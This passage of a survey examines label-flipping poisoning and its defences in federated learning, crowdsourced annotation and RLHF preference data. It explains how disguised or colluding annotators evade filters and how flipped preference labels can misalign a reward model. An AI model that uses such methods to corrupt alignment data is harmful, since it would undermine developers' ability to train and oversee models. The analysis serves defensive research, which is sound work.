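They then attacked norm-bounding, multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. The attacker knew which defence was in use and adjusted the amount of mislabelled data to get past it. When 1% of clients were malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most cases. Norm-bounding, which is the simplest of the three and requires the least computation, protected the model about as well as the others.

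FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, gives less weight to clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, whereas Krum selects updates that are close to many others. As Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) explain in *GShield*, FoolsGold assumes that malicious clients tend to send similar updates. This is plausible if ten clients all relabel dogs as cats while honest clients have varied data. But a single attacker has no other malicious client to resemble, and FoolsGold could wrongly reduce the weight of honest clients with very similar data.

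### GShield

Sameera K. M. and colleagues' own defence learns what honest updates look like before it starts to filter them. During the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server assumes that no client is attacking. In each of these rounds it does the following:

1. It takes the part of each update that belongs to the network's last layer and measures how closely these parts agree in direction.
2. It divides the clients into two groups by these similarities and treats the larger, denser group as honest.
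3. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that group.

In later rounds, the server computes |s − μ|/σ for each client's similarity s and excludes clients whose result exceeds a cut-off. For example, with μ = 0.8, σ = 0.05 and a cut-off of 2, it would keep clients with similarities between 0.7 and 0.9.

In the tests, 25 of 50 clients took part in each round, and the malicious ones relabelled one class as another after five safe rounds. The table gives the recall of the mislabelled class. The first two data sets contain records of network traffic, and FLAME is an earlier defence against backdoors.

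| Data set | Malicious clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 5% | 36.1% | 14.6% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 79.5% |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 10% | 60.2% | 76.0% | 79.9% | 74.8% | 88.4% |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 25% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 94.5% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
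| Fashion-MNIST | 25% | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| EMNIST digits | 25% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield's largest gains come from one data set. The 43% to 65% improvement in targeted-class accuracy claimed in the abstract matches the first row of the table, where GShield beat FLAME by 43 points and the trimmed mean by 65. On Fashion-MNIST with the same share of malicious clients, GShield beat its best rival by only 0.4 points.

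The results on CIC-Darknet2020 are also erratic. All five methods did better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, and the trimmed mean's recall rose from 14.6% to 76.0%. Adding attackers should not improve the results, so chance probably had a large effect on these figures. The comparison leaves out plain averaging under attack, so it is hard to tell how much the older defences helped.

The attackers in these tests did not adapt to GShield, and Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave adaptive and colluding attackers to future work. An attacker who flipped only some of his labels would send an update closer to the honest ones, and it might stay within the cut-off. An attacker who started during the initial safe rounds could distort the server's estimate of normal behaviour. He would also lose little by waiting until those rounds were over, since Tolpegin and colleagues found that early attacks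 have almost no lasting effect.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Most of these defences treat an unusual update as a sign of an attack, but honest clients can have unusual data. Suppose four of ten honest clients have photographs of dogs and report a change of +1.0 to a weight that helps the network recognise dogs. The other six have no dog photographs and report −0.1. The plain average raises the weight by 0.34, so the network learns about dogs, but the median lowers it by 0.1, which is slightly in the wrong direction.

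An honest client with no dog images can look like a malicious one that relabels its dogs. Training on an image not labelled "dog" pushes down the network's score for "dog" in proportion to p, the probability that the network gives that class. If a malicious client labels 100 dogs as "cat" and p = 0.7 for each, the total push is 70. An honest client produces the same total with 700 cats that look slightly like dogs, with p = 0.1 for each. The pushes still differ in direction because they depend on the images' features, but this difference may be small for similar classes.

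Nguyen and colleagues warn that privacy rules and differences between clients' data make malicious updates harder to detect. A strict filter may remove honest people with rare handwriting or unusual vocabulary, which makes the model worse for them, but a looser filter lets more attackers through.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield on uneven data, drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5. Lower values make the clients more different. Nguyen and colleagues class values from about 0.3 to 1 as medium unevenness and values of 0.1 or less as extreme, so GShield's results do not show how well it works when clients have very unusual data.

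When classes are unevenly spread across clients, an attacker can have more influence over one class than their share of clients suggests. If only five of 100 clients have recordings of trucks, and each has the same number, an attacker who controls three of those five controls 60% of the truck labels with 3% of the clients.

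## Spammers and adversaries among paid annotators

Unlike the server in federated learning, a developer who pays people to label data can see every label and which account gave it. The developer can also buy several labels for the same item. Customers of crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk commonly do this and combine the answers with an algorithm, the simplest being majority vote. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

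An attacker on such a platform controls some of the workers. Their wrong answers become label flips only where they change the combined label.

Wrong answers come from three kinds of worker. A careless worker tries to answer correctly but makes many mistakes. As *Minority Reports* (2025) notes, annotation often pays little, so some workers lose interest and put in little effort. A spammer answers without looking at the items, so the answers carry no information about them. An adversary works out the correct answer and gives the other one.

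Researchers disagree about what counts as a spammer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) contrasts definitions in which spammers answer at random with one in which they deliberately repeat patterns to finish quickly. It also notes that genuine workers sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) lists 14 data sets in which the workers' average error rate ranges from 11% to 51%. Five of the sets include a worker who was always wrong, but some workers in those sets gave only one label. The Bird set is more informative because all 39 workers labelled all 108 items. Its worst worker was wrong 68% of the time. Random guessing would very rarely produce so many errors, so this worker may have confused the two classes.

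### Estimating labels and accuracy together

A majority vote counts every worker equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that learns how far to trust each worker, even if the developer knows none of the true labels. In the version for two labels, each worker has two unknown rates. For spam filtering, α is the probability that the worker answers "spam" when the email is spam, and β is the probability that he answers "legitimate" when it is legitimate. The method works as follows:

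1. Take the majority vote as a first estimate of every label.
2. Estimate each worker's α and β by comparing his answers with the current labels. Also estimate π, the share of emails that are spam.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each email is spam.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing. Label an email "spam" if its probability is above one half.

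Step 3 applies Bayes' rule and assumes workers make their mistakes independently. It starts from log(π/(1 − π)) and, for each worker, adds log(α/(1 − β)) if they answered "spam" or log((1 − α)/β) if they answered "legitimate". The total is the log odds that the email is spam.

If a worker is equally accurate on both classes, so that α = β = p, an answer of "spam" adds log(p/(1 − p)) and an answer of "legitimate" subtracts it. This quantity, the worker's weight, is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9, 1.39 at 0.8 and 0.41 at 0.6. A spammer at 0.5 has a weight of zero. A consistent liar at 0.2 has a weight of −1.39, so the method reverses his answers, which are then as informative as those of an honest worker at 0.8.

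Suppose five workers agreed with the majority on 90%, 80%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the emails. The first calls a certain email spam and the other four call it legitimate. With π = 0.5, the weights give 2.20 − 1.39 − 1.39 − 0 + 1.39 = 0.81, which is a 69% probability of spam despite the four-to-one vote for legitimate. In the next round, this email counts mostly in the first worker's favour, which tends to raise his estimated accuracy further.

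The table shows how often the combined label is correct when three workers with an accuracy of 0.8 and two other workers label the same item. The weighted vote uses the workers' true accuracies.

| Accuracy of the other two workers | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 (spammers) | 82.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.2 (consistent liars) | 65.4% | 94.2% |

A known liar's answer is less useful when there are more than two classes, because it rules out one class but doesn't reveal the right one. Even so, *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) reports that its methods could identify malicious workers and use their answers to improve the crowd's accuracy.

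The method cannot tell from the workers' answers alone whether its labels are right or all reversed, because the answers would be exactly as likely if every true label were reversed and every accuracy p became 1 − p. Starting from the majority vote makes the method favour the labels that agree with the majority, so it depends on most answers being right. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 normal workers and five experts working alongside up to 40 saboteurs. The best probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers, although their results varied more from run to run as saboteurs joined.

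### The spammer score

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone who is equally likely to answer "spam" whether or not the email is spam. That means α = 1 − β, which leads to the score

S = (α + β − 1)².

A perfect worker scores 1 and a spammer scores 0. The score is better than accuracy at finding spammers when one class is much more common than the other. If 90% of the mail is spam, a worker who labels 90% of messages "spam" at random is right 82% of the time, but his α is 0.9 and his β is 0.1, so his score is 0.

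A low score identifies useless workers, but liars can score as high as honest workers. For example, a liar with α = β = 0.2 scores 0.36, the same as an honest worker with α = β = 0.8. Raykar and Yu intended this, since Dawid and Skene's method can reverse the liar's answers. Their own algorithm repeatedly removes the workers who seem to be spammers and re-estimates the labels from the rest.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

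An adversary who always lies is easy to detect, so he does better to tell the truth most of the time. Suppose one worker has an estimated accuracy of 0.9 and labels the same items as five honest workers, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.6. His log-odds weight is 2.20 and theirs total 2.03, so he decides every label, even when all five disagree with him.

If the annotator's true accuracy is 0.9, the developer still gains overall, because a majority vote of the other five would be right only 68% of the time. But the annotator can still carry out a targeted attack by choosing which tenth of the labels to get wrong.

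An adversarial annotator can do more damage because the method estimates his accuracy using labels he helped decide. Once he has flipped an item's label, the next round treats his false answer as probably correct and the honest answers as probable mistakes. His estimated accuracy can then rise above his true accuracy. He can flip labels most easily on items where the honest workers are already divided.

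Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, turned this idea into an optimized attack. The attacker controls a few workers and chooses their answers to maximise

(number of combined labels changed) + λ × (sum of the α and β estimated for his workers).

The second term rewards answers that make the attacker's workers look reliable. The problem is nested, like the attacks on SVMs, because the attacker has to run the method of Dawid and Skene to learn how a set of answers would affect the result. As in PGA, he treats his workers' answers as fractional values and searches with gradient steps. His workers end up lying on the items where they can change the result and agreeing with the honest workers on the rest.

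Miao and colleagues tested the attack on real workers' answers about whether a smile showed genuine enjoyment, whether two product descriptions matched, and whether a tweet was positive about a company. They added malicious workers who each labelled about as many items as the average honest worker, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Data set | Items | Honest workers | Answers per item | Combined labels changed, 27% of workers malicious |
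|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | Nearly 50% |
| Products | 8,315 | 176 | 3.0 | No more than about 30% |
| Tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | No more than about 2% |

The last two figures are the highest values on the scales of the published plots. Malicious workers who answered at random, or who always contradicted the expected label, had only a marginal effect on the results for the smiles.

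The attack also worked with only two malicious workers. They gave 250 answers each, together less than 3% of all answers, but changed more than 10% of the smile labels, or at least 213 images. In the plots of estimated reliability, the disguised workers ranked high among the honest ones, while workers who always contradicted the others stood out at the bottom.

These figures count every changed label, and some of the changes may have corrected honest workers' mistakes. But choosing every label by coin toss would change half of them, so when the figure is near 50%, the labels reflect little of the honest workers' judgement.

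In the main tests, the attacker knew every honest answer. Miao and colleagues defend this by supposing that he could eavesdrop on the platform. When he knew the answers for only some of the items, down to 30%, the attack still beat both simple strategies, but by a smaller margin. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes a similar attack, in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones and target particular items, that also worked with partial knowledge.

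### Penalties for conflict

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) look for adversaries by treating workers with unusual patterns of disagreement as suspects. They assume only that most workers are honest, not that adversaries answer in any particular way.

Their soft penalty assigns one penalty point to each answer given for a disputed item and splits it equally among the workers who gave that answer. If four workers say "spam" and one says "legitimate", each of the four gets 0.25 and the fifth gets 1. A worker's final penalty is the average over the disputed items they labelled. This catches workers who give the same answer to everything, if enough workers are honest and accurate. The share of honest workers times their average accuracy must exceed one half, as it does when 70% of workers are honest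 and their average accuracy is 0.8.

Colluders can defeat the soft penalty if they can choose their items. Suppose 100 honest workers who never make mistakes label 50 items each, so each of 1,000 items gets five correct answers. Six colluders then label all 1,000 items wrongly. They make up less than 6% of the workers, but they win every vote six to five. Each colluder's average penalty is 1/6 and each honest worker's is 1/5, so the developer would remove honest workers first. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that in such a case both majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method get every label wrong.

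They designed their hard penalty for this attack. For each disputed item, one worker on each side takes a full point, and the algorithm picks these workers to spread the points as evenly as possible. Each worker's points are summed, not averaged. In the example, the 1,000 points for wrong answers can fall only on the six colluders, who get about 167 each. The 1,000 points for correct answers are spread over 100 honest workers, who get about 10 each. If the developer then labels each item with the answer from whichever of its two penalised workers has fewer points, all 1,000 labels are correct.

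The colluders could try a subtler strategy, but the number of labels they can corrupt is limited. When honest workers make no mistakes, k colluders can corrupt at most as many labels as the total points the top 2k honest workers would have without an attack. Here that is 12 × 10 = 120 labels out of 1,000. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that some strategy corrupts at least half as many labels as the total points of the top k − 1 workers, which is 25 labels here.

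No method that relies on the answers alone can remove the threat entirely. If one honest worker and one adversary label the same items, and the adversary always gives the opposite answer, nothing in the answers shows which of them is honest. If r honest workers label each item, k colluders can corrupt at least roughly k/(2r) labels, however the developer combines the answers.

The upper limit is much weaker on real data because it adds all the items labeled by any honest worker who makes mistakes. If every honest worker sometimes makes mistakes, the limit covers every item.

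Jagabathula and colleagues also removed suspect workers from five real data sets. The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels before and after they used the hard penalty to remove up to ten workers. In the third and fourth sets, workers judged whether a document was relevant to a topic.

| Data set | Answers per item | Majority vote | After removal | Dawid–Skene type | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
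| Sentence inference | 10 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Order of events | 10 | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Relevance, smaller set | 2.9 | 74.3% | 80.5% | 70.2% | 81.2% |
| Relevance, larger set | 5.5 | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Tweets | 5.0 | 69.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 71.7% |

They report an average improvement of 9.8% across six ways of combining answers, but much of it comes from one algorithm that handles uneven workloads badly and improved by 30.2%. They also chose how many workers to remove by looking at the true labels, which a developer cannot do. Across all the numbers of removed workers they tried, removal by the hard penalty matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases and lowered it in the other 30%.

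Many of the removed workers gave the same answer at least 95% of the time or answered independently of the truth. Some were accurate on only one class, which on the tweets may have been an honest difference of opinion. These patterns don't look like careful sabotage. Miao and colleagues predict that their disguised workers would escape this kind of filter by agreeing with the majority on some items, but they report no test of this.

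### Gold questions, random assignment and extra answers

Developers can catch spammers cheaply with gold questions, which are items they mix in with the others and whose correct labels they already know. If a worker must get 14 of 20 right, someone who tosses a coin passes 5.8% of the time and an honest worker with an accuracy of 0.8 passes 91.3% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 16 cuts the spammer's chance to 0.6%, but the honest worker then fails more than a third of the time. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that correct labels for the gold questions also cost money.

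A test at the start doesn't stop a worker who answers carefully until he passes. Hidden gold questions are harder to evade, but colluders can find them if everyone gets the same ones. Suppose each worker receives the same 20 gold questions and 480 others, drawn at random from about 10,000. Two colluders who compare lists will find the 20 gold questions and about 23 ordinary items in common. With a third colluder, all three lists will share only about one ordinary item besides the gold questions. The colluders can then answer the gold questions correctly and lie elsewhere. A larger pool of gold questions, with a different selection for each worker, would make this harder.

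Gold questions that colluders cannot recognise can protect the developer even when honest workers are a minority, which voting cannot do. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) study workers who rate the quality of items while a manager checks a few items himself. They prove that the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of workers, even if the unreliable workers behave in the worst possible way. If half the items are good and the manager tolerates 10% bad ones in his selection, he needs on the order of 200 checks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But by the same formula, each worker would have to give about 740,000 ratings when 30% of workers are reliable, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

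Random assignment keeps colluders from gathering on the same items. If the six colluders from the earlier example had each received 50 random items, the chance of all six getting a given item would have been 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million, so they could hardly ever have outvoted five honest workers. A disguised worker can still earn a high weight under random assignment, however. Miao and colleagues drew the malicious workers' items at random and still changed nearly half the smile labels.

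Collecting more answers per item reduces the errors caused by independent mistakes. If each worker is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three answers, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven. More answers also reduce the influence of a small group of colluders. If a tenth of the workers agree to give the same false answer and everyone else is always right, the colluders outvote the others on 2.8% of items with three randomly chosen workers per item and 0.9% with five.

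The attack on the tweets probably failed because each tweet had 20 answers. The number of answers can't explain all the results, though, since the products had fewer answers per item than the smiles but lost fewer labels. Honest workers may have agreed more often about products than about smiles.

The protection also depends on colluders being a minority. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents an efficient method for estimating workers' error rates even when almost half of them collude perfectly, as long as the others err independently and at a constant rate.

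### Annotators who copy a language model

Workers who get their answers from the same language model have the same effect as colluders, even if they have never met. Suppose three of five workers paste in answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and the other two work independently and are equally accurate. The three always form a majority, so the combined label is right 80% of the time, compared with 94.2% for five independent workers. The Dawid and Skene method makes this worse because it assigns high accuracy to the three workers based on their agreement.

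*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score workers without gold questions. The developer obtains a language model's labels for some of the same items and measures how much workers agree with each other beyond what those labels explain. Two workers who merely copy the model have no extra agreement. Zhang and colleagues prove that the score works under certain conditions and report that it detected low-effort cheating in real data sets. The score would probably work less well if the workers used a model whose labels differed greatly from those of the developer's model.

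Developers sometimes show annotators a model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) collected more than 7,000 labels on subjective tasks from 410 annotators, some of them after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its F1 score on some labels was as much as 0.56 higher than when they used labels from unassisted annotators. Correlated errors can therefore hide a model's mistakes as well as cause them. The tasks had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment doesn't give a flip rate.

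### Flipped preference labels

Developers of language models also pay people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate the fewest label flips an attacker needs to produce a particular reward model. Their reward model scores each answer with a weighted sum of n features, where the weights are learned. If the features stay fixed during training, the labels affect the weights only through n totals, one for each feature.

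For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and annotators preferred the shorter answer in four comparisons, where the answers differed by 100, 100, 100 and 300 words. An attacker who wants the model to reward long answers could flip the first three labels. Flipping only the fourth would produce exactly the same reward model, because it changes the total length difference between preferred and rejected answers by the same amount.

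When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of flips have the same effect, and a linear program can find the smallest. Kusaka and colleagues use this to reduce the number of flips in existing attacks, and report the largest reductions when there were few features relative to comparisons. The attack on direct preference optimization described earlier also relies on the effects of flips adding up.

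In the theory, the attacker can change the probability of each label by any fraction, whereas a real label is either flipped or left alone. The attacker also sees the whole labelled data set, which an ordinary annotator would not. According to Kusaka and colleagues, existing defences gave limited protection in two earlier studies of attackers who flip only preference labels.

A training platform could also make these flips. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious platform that picks out the comparisons on one topic and reverses some or all of their labels, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences on that topic.

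The methods for finding bad annotators only partly apply to preference labels. They need several people to judge the same comparison, because they detect bad annotators by how often they disagree with others. Honest annotators also disagree about which answer is better, so a filter that penalises disagreement can't distinguish an annotator with unusual tastes from one who lies.
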